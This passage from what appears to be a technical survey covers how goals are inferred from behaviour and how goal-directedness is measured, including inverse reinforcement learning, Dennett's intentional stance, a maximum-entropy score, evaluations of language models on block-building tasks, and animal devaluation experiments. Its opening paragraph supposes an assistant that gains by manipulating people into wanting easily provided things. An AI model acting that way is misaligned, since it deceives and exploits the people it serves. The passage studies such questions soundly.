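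The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing manipulative advertisements. One pair describes a rational person who now wants the product, while another describes a person whose wants have not changed but whose choices the advertiser has overridden. Both pairs fit the person's entire policy, including how they act under manipulation. An assistant that gives some weight to the first description could gain by making people want things that are easy to provide.

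### Evidence from several environments

Observers can learn more about an agent's goal by watching it in several environments. In the locked-office example, a rational robot with reward A would settle at office 1 and one with reward B at office 2. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh found in 2016 that watching an optimal agent under every possible set of dynamics resolves all ambiguity about its reward except the scale and zero point, which don't affect the agent's preferences.

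Changing how much the agent discounts the future can also help tell rewards apart. When γ is 0.9, the original and shaped rewards in the corridor make a Boltzmann-rational robot behave identically, because leaving office 3 loses the robot 1 unit under both. When γ is 0.5, leaving still loses it 1 unit under the original reward, but 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 units under the shaped one. With β at 1, a robot with the original reward would then stay about 2.7 times as often as it went up, and a robot with the shaped reward about 148 times as often.

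Both methods use more than one policy. They assume that the reward stays the same while the policy changes, and that the observer knows how the agent plans. Without the second assumption, observing the agent in more environments doesn't single out one reward. A planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward can return one table for the open corridor and another for the corridor with a locked office, so a reward of zero still fits everything the observer has seen.

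### Assumptions about the planner

Most researchers therefore start with an assumption about how people choose. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume either that people are optimal, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they maximise causal entropy, which roughly means combining high reward with choices that are as random as possible. All three assumptions treat people as roughly optimal with some noise, so they are wrong in most real situations.

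Such an assumption can give a definite answer, but the answer may be false. An observer who assumes that the robot is optimal will conclude that it wants to be at office 3, even if it wants to be at office 2 and always goes too far. Further observation will only strengthen this mistaken belief, since the robot overshoots every time. Researchers have had some success inferring people's preferences while also modelling particular faults, such as short-sighted planning, but this requires knowing which faults to look for.

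In an interview on AXRP (2020), Shah described a less restrictive approach, which learns the planner along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one such method promising. It starts with a planner that is optimal apart from noise, then adjusts that planner to fit a person who errs systematically. The starting point matters because it favours planners that are close to rational over those that ignore their reward or pursue its opposite.

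Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because they specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, and observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is possible only because people share such assumptions.

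### Evidence from the mechanism

Facts about how an agent chooses can distinguish between goals that fit its actions equally well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

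Alice may call because she wants Bob's money, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her call could have come from a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. It could also have come from one that estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The two programs have opposite goals in this hand, but both call. Someone who could read Alice's program would know much more about what she wants than someone who saw only the call.

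The two programs have different policies. If Bob had seemed nervous, the program whose goal is to take his money would still have called, while the one whose goal is for him to win would have folded. An observer could therefore tell them apart by watching more hands, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, but would have to assume something about how well Alice reads cards and people.

Reading the program also requires interpretation. The variables in Alice's programs have helpful names, such as "P_win" for her chance of winning, and the reader has to trust that these names are accurate. A human brain has no such labels, so an investigator would first have to work out what its states represent.

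## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Some researchers would see no need to inspect Alice's program, because they hold that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps an observer predict what the system does. If they are right, the system's internal workings matter only through the actions they produce, and we can tell from its policy how far it pursues a given goal.

### Purpose and feedback

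An early version of this view comes from the beginnings of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied an object only through its output and how that output relates to its input, deliberately leaving out its internal organisation. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target therefore behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't heading for any final position, even though its maker had a purpose.

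They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They define negative feedback more exactly: signals from the goal correct the object's course according to how far off it is. A torpedo gets such signals all the way to its target. A snake striking at a frog gets none once the strike has begun, so they class the strike as purposeful but without feedback.

A policy shows whether behaviour involves feedback. A robot that goes up three times and then stays put, whatever it senses, gets from office 0 to office 3, just as the corridor robot does. But if somebody carries each robot from office 2 back to office 1 on the way, the corridor robot will still reach office 3, while the other will stop at office 2.

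The 1943 definition gives no way to choose between goals that fit equally well, such as the 16 that fit the corridor table. It also doesn't distinguish degrees of purpose within a class.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of goal-directedness. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. The alternatives are the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics to the system's parts, and the design stance, which assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* notes that people usually use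 the physical stance on a computer only when something breaks.

If the intentional stance reliably gives many correct predictions of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. Dennett's later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), counts it as an intentional system "whatever its innards".

Dennett requires the intentional stance to provide predictions that the observer couldn't otherwise get. Without this requirement, the stance would seem to apply to too many things. For example, an observer could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the observer already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

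How well an observer can predict behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires depends on the observer. Suppose Martians could predict people's every movement from physics alone. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, for example, the market would have reacted in the same way if the stockbroker had dialled with different finger movements or somebody else had placed the order. Observers can choose whether to attribute beliefs and desires, but how well doing so predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

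Dennett does not quantify how well the intentional stance works. He also accepts that two rival interpretations of a person could be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent:

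P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the recorded actions, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose the corridor robot starts at office 0 and goes up three times. If it is an agent, its goal is equally likely to be any of the five offices, and it makes mistakes at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. The three moves have a probability of 1/4 if the goal is office 3 or office 4, and are much less likely under the other goals. The average over all five goals is about 0.119. If the robot is a device, it has a separate, unknown tendency for each office. It has acted only once at each of three offices, so the earlier moves don't help to predict the later ones, and the probability of the moves, M_d, is (1/3)³, or about 0.037. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore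 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.037), or about 0.76.

If the observer instead considers devices that ignore the office number and favour some actions over others, three ups in a row have a probability of 1/10. The probability of an agent then drops to 0.54, although the record hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on what the observer considers, and they call it subjective.

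Their own tests use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions have four possible goals, one per balloon. The device descriptions choose a move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| What the system does | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
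| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight run to the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The system that wasted 30 steps still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

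In another test, the system heads for one balloon and then turns back towards another. The device descriptions score 64.5 and the agent descriptions 92.1 (lower is better), so the system looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improves to 30.3 and the system looks like an agent instead.

The results therefore depend on which goals the observer lists. An observer who considered only goals of arriving somewhere would probably classify the security guard who walks back and forth between two rooms as a device. Calling a system an "agent" here also doesn't mean that it plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose policy network plays well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and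 predicts a great deal.

### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better one can predict a policy from a goal than by guessing at random.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The analyst first draws a causal model with three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

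The analyst then needs to know what a mouse with this utility would do. Assuming a perfect mouse would be unfair to clumsy ones, so the analyst considers every level of success that some policy could achieve. For each level, the model policy is the most random one that achieves it, because that assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The score uses whichever model policy predicts the actual policy best:

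MEG(π) = max over model policies p of E_π[ Σ ( log p(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

For the mouse, the model policies have the Boltzmann form

p(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

and the best one has β = ln 2, which makes p(towards) equal to 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

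Doubling the utility leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves. Multiplying the utility by −1 also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that flees the cheese scores as high for wanting it as a mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. For anyone who objects, they suggest making the score negative if the policy does worse than random:

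| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The sign shows only whether the mouse does well or badly by a given utility, so the ambiguity between planners and rewards remains.

Once the analyst has fixed the causal model and the utility, the score depends only on the policy. The model policies come from the causal model and the utility, and π enters the formula only through the average. The table, comparison and search programs have the same policy, so they must score the same. Suppose each starts at office 0, makes four moves and gets a utility of 1 for every move that ends at office 3. Only "up, up, up, stay" earns the highest total, so all three programs score 4 ln 3 ≈ 4.39, the maximum for four choices among three actions.

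### When nobody knows the utility

If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For example, the class could contain every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Since the scale and zero point don't matter, there are only three cases to consider: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

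The class of utility functions must be restricted, because if the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as every policy maximises a reward for following that policy. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so scoring it against utilities over that text would reveal very little about how goal-directed it is.

Larger problems need a search. A computer starts with some β, works out the model policy, and compares its average utility with that of the actual policy. It raises β if the actual policy's average is higher and lowers β if it is lower. When the utility function is unknown, the computer can represent it with a neural network, which it adjusts along with β. The search may stop before it finds the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound.

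MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version:

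| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found when the reward is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The paper reports that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, although it actually rises slightly between three goal squares and four. The score for an unknown reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the score for an unknown reward is lower than the score for the actual reward. That would be impossible if the search had found the best function in a class that included the actual reward, so either the search stopped early or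 the network couldn't express that reward.

In the other experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. With 10 per cent random actions, its score for the actual reward was 2.4, and with 50 per cent it was 0.2. When the reward was unknown, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems too large for an agent that usually does the right thing. A likely explanation is that the model policies are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose, while this agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. A model policy that does as badly as the agent has to be much more random overall, so it predicts the agent's good moves poorly. The score therefore depends partly on whether the agent makes the same kind of mistakes as the model policies.

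A high score for a variable also doesn't show whether the agent cares about that variable or only about something it affects. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect one variable only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. An agent pursuing an outcome for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow, which helps an observer who wants early evidence of a distant goal.

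### Stones, black holes and other mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Several of its objections concern goals that the agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, for example, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

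The formula gives the opposite result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions have no causal influence on a utility, every policy scores zero for that utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid where the mouse has no such influence, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This is true but not a problem for the measure, because a random policy also scores zero when there is cheese to find. A stone in place of the mouse scores zero too, because it can do only one thing and a random guess predicts that perfectly.

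A hungry mouse searching an empty grid also scores zero. This case is more awkward, because most people would say the mouse wants cheese. The best reply is that the score measures evidence of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that the goal is absent. An observer who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can test this in a grid that contains some.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proposition covers this, because the mouse's choice leads to different states on the way. But the definition gives a score of zero even without the proposition, because the only model policy is the random one if all policies have the same expected utility. The result changes if the utility also depends on when the mouse falls in. A mouse that always takes the shorter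 of two routes would then score 0.69. So the score depends on how the analyst describes the outcome, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but under each description it measures goal-directedness with respect to a different utility function.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or only to stop being hungry, and in a grid with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same moves. In the corridor robot example, the predictions can differ slightly. Suppose the utility is now 1 for each move that ends at office 3 or office 4. On the fourth move, "stay" and "up" are equally good, so the best model policy gives each a probability of 1/2. The robot's score falls from 4.39 to 4 ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 3.70. The narrower goal therefore scores higher, even if the engineer who installed the table wanted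 the robot to end up at either charger.

An observer can replace the cheese with cream cheese, or offer the protein separately, and see where the mouse goes. This rules out some candidate goals but never all of them, because someone can always add another condition to the goal. Hypotheses about other things have the same problem, since any finite set of tests is consistent with several of them. A high score for "wants cheese" therefore doesn't rule out an even higher score for a more specific goal that nobody thought to test.

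The last objection concerns other agents. Two mice may smell the same cheese, and each may see the other's decision while making its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal model then contains a loop, which this kind of model doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to avoid the loop, but they require assumptions about what the mice know, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially.

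Part of this problem comes from how the example is set up. If each mouse sees the other's previous move instead of its present one, the loop disappears. An analyst can then hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the environment and score the other. The score is relative to that companion, just as it was already relative to the grid. The method works less well if both mice keep changing their policies in response to each other, because there is then no fixed environment in which to work out the model policies.

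### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They think this follows from Dennett's approach, because several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid. But Dennett used the phrase in their title, "in the eye of the beholder", to describe the view he was rejecting.

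They are right that nobody can compute a score without first choosing the variables, the candidate goals and the kinds of mistake to allow for. Each choice can change the result, as the corridor robot's drop from 0.76 to 0.54 shows. But once two analysts agree on those choices, they can settle a disagreement about the score by finding out who made the error, so the score isn't a matter of taste. The same is true of Abel and colleagues' frames.

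The claim that there is "no objective measure" is therefore fair if it means that no single number describes how goal-directed a system is regardless of the analyst's choices, but too strong if it means that the result depends on the observer's opinion. Some comparisons hold under many choices. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 never scores below a random one, whatever utility the analyst assigns to getting the cheese. Other comparisons depend heavily on the choices, such as one between a mouse with one decision and a chess program with fifty, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions.

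Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They would rather put several agents in a realistic simulation and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops. But observers will still have to decide what counts as persistence or a change of goal.

### Willingness and ability in language models

A low score can also mean that an agent is trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

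GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Their tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It isn't given their heights but can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so measuring a block several times gives a better estimate.

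Everitt and colleagues give the model the measuring task alone and record its errors to find out what it is able to do. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17 centimetres and the model 16.5, the model's score would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

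The other tasks are to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while random disturbances and irrelevant text interrupt the work, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built the towers without taking them, and the towers were poor. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet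 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and may have been fully goal-directed.

Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better with this guidance than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause.

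The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

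This method still relies only on behaviour. A language model's policy covers every possible prompt, including "measure this block" and "build the tallest tower", and the score compares the model's responses to these prompts. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that the model tries harder on the small job than on the large one. If it is equally lazy on both, they will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. They also measure only how directed the model is towards the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may stop measuring, even though it is goal-directed, because it is pursuing the competing goal of brevity.

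The formula is undefined for the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability in this way might deal with these cases. If nothing the agent can do makes any difference, full use of its ability does no better than chance, and the score is zero divided by zero.

The models in that study are now old, so its scores may not hold for newer ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a later model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, finds its way through grids with walls. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on incidental features of a particular layout.

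They also added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance.

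The pull towards the key is clearer than its effect on success, but the reason for it is uncertain. The model might treat collecting keys as a goal, or it might go to keys out of habit because they usually open something. Either would produce the detours that Arghal and colleagues recorded. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if picking up a key had some new and unwelcome effect, such as locking the way to the goal, and the model had information about that effect.

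## Whether the agent would adapt if its actions had other effects

If picking up a key locked the way to the goal, a model whose only aim was to reach the goal would leave keys alone once it had learned about the lock. A model that went to keys out of habit would keep collecting them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had other effects. To apply this definition, an observer has to compare the policies a system would have in different environments.

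A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other rock could block the pipe better, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and water would get past it.

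Anyone who judges a system only by what it actually does could miss whether it would adapt if its actions had other effects. Kenton and colleagues note that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices might classify the rock as an agent. Scores computed from one policy have the same weakness. Suppose an analyst treats the rock's size as its action, lists ten possible sizes and assigns a utility to stopping the water. If only the rock's actual size stops the water, the rock gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, ln 10.

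### Finding out what a mouse wants

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right without seeing where the cheese is, and because the floor is icy, it may slip and end up on the opposite side. Kenton and colleagues describe this with three ordinary variables, which they call object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on what comes before it:

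| Ordinary variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| D, the direction the mouse chooses | the mouse's policy |
| X, the square where it ends up | p, the probability that it ends up on the side it chose |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | q, the probability that the cheese is on the right |

Testing for agency requires changing the mechanisms, for example by making the floor more slippery for every trial. This changes p, and the mouse can learn about the change from experience, so the experimenter has to wait until it has finished learning before recording its policy. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square once is not enough, because that changes X but not the ice. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where some agents know about a change and others don't.

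Suppose p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The best choice changes with p and q:

| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
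| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that always goes right does as well as any mouse could when p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. But like the rock, it wouldn't adapt, because it would still go right if the cheese moved to the left. A mouse that learns would switch, but only if the change were big enough to make left the better choice. If p fell only to 0.6, even a perfect learner would keep going right, because right would still be the best choice.

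The learning mouse responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but it presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. An experimenter can check this by cutting the links between the variables:

1. Hand out cheese at random, so that the mouse's position makes no difference. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.
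2. Look for anything that getting the cheese leads to, and cut that link too. There is nothing in this model, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of the direction it chooses. The mouse stops responding when the cheese moves, so it had been responding because its choice had an effect.

Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second. They call the arrow terminal if it remains when the variable at its start has no effects, but disappears when the variable at its end has none. Their procedure labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a utility and the variable at the end a decision. In this example, getting the cheese is a utility, the mouse's direction is a decision, and the mouse's position is neither.

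A mouse that reliably avoided cheese would produce the same arrows. They show what the mouse responds to, but the observer can conclude that it wants the cheese only by assuming that it chooses well.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure works under several assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every change, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism at will. The procedure can go wrong when an assumption fails. For example, it treats a human and a robot as one agent if they share a utility.

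The results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer either reads correctly or doesn't. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the analyst leaves out the reading. Abel and colleagues cite this dependence to support their claim that agency is relative to a frame.

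### Where the adaptation happens

Suppose somebody replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. The thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is too cold. Because it doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together are an agent.

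A reinforcement learning policy that can't change after training will usually keep acting as it did before, even if its actions now have different effects. Training in the new environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, although the frozen policy generally isn't.

| System | Adapts as it runs? | Adapts if we include how it came about? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes, through its designers |
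| Frozen policy | usually no | yes, through training |
| Rock in the pipe | no | no, unless somebody chose it to fit |

The corridor robot also depends on its engineer. Suppose its motors are reversed, so that "up" takes it down one office and "down" takes it up. With the five-entry table, it goes from office 2 to office 1, then to office 0, and stays there. The comparison program does the same, and so does the search program unless somebody corrects its model of the corridor. An engineer who knew about the motors could have installed a table that works.

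Kenton and colleagues think it is often right to include the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. But this makes the test easy to pass, since most makers would have designed their tools differently if they had known the tools would have different effects. The engineer would have wanted the robot with the reversed motors to reach office 3, but that doesn't mean it will. To predict what a system will do after its circumstances change, we need to ask whether it can adapt without its makers.

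A network's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that language models adjust their responses to the conversation so far without changing their parameters. Such a model might learn during a conversation that one of its tools now works differently, and change how it uses that tool.

It can be hard to say what counts as a policy in a physical system. Ryan Carey, commenting on a 2022 forum post by zac_kenton, also called *Discovering Agents*, asks whether a spinal reflex has one, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He would like to define "proper agents", which would include humans,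 as those that can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or evolved again. He describes these thoughts as half-developed.

### Rats and a food they no longer like

Psychologists had already used a similar test on individual animals. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as those an animal performs with the goal in memory, and habits as more automatic. Both kinds of rat press the lever during training, so watching them press doesn't show which rats are acting out of habit.

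Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. After training, Adams and Dickinson gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that they did this by making the rats ill with lithium chloride. Adams and Dickinson then let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food.

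Leaving out the food was essential because, if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned from experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat pressing only out of habit had no reason to press less, because nothing bad had ever followed a press. The control group showed whether an aversion to just any food would make rats press less.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have learned something about which food the lever produced, and their pressing depended on how much they now valued that food.

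An action can be goal-directed at first and become a habit with longer training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that Adams first found, and others confirmed, that rats stop responding to devaluation after extensive training. In a recent experiment, reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice fill up on one of two flavours of liquid food for 45 minutes before a test. This reduces the food's value without making the animals ill. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

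A rat that keeps pressing a lever hasn't necessarily formed a habit, because it may not yet know that it dislikes the food. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats became ill once after earning sugar solution. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could respond to the change in value without another taste.

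Balleine and colleagues suspected that whether illness made rats perform an action less depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Straight afterwards, half the rats had an injection that made them ill. The other half had it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. The first action could therefore look like a habit when the rat only lacked information about the sugar.

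Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, while the action still has the same effect. This is not quite the change in Kenton and colleagues' definition, and an agent could cope with one but not the other. For example, it could store a successor representation, a table M(s, s′) of how much time it expects to spend in each later state s′ if it starts from s, with less weight on the distant future. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of starting from s is

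V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If a food loses its value, the agent only has to change R, and all its values adjust without planning. But if a door closes, M is wrong and the agent has to relearn it. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows that stored predictions like M can produce choices that look like planning. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people sometimes have the same difficulty adapting when the effects of their actions change.

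*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of change. People learn two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third images swapped, and choose between the two first images. Either swap makes the previously worse sequence the better one, but an agent that relies on its original table of predictions would notice only the swapped rewards.

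### What an agent intends

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were sure to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

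The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with some other policy π̂ that it could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

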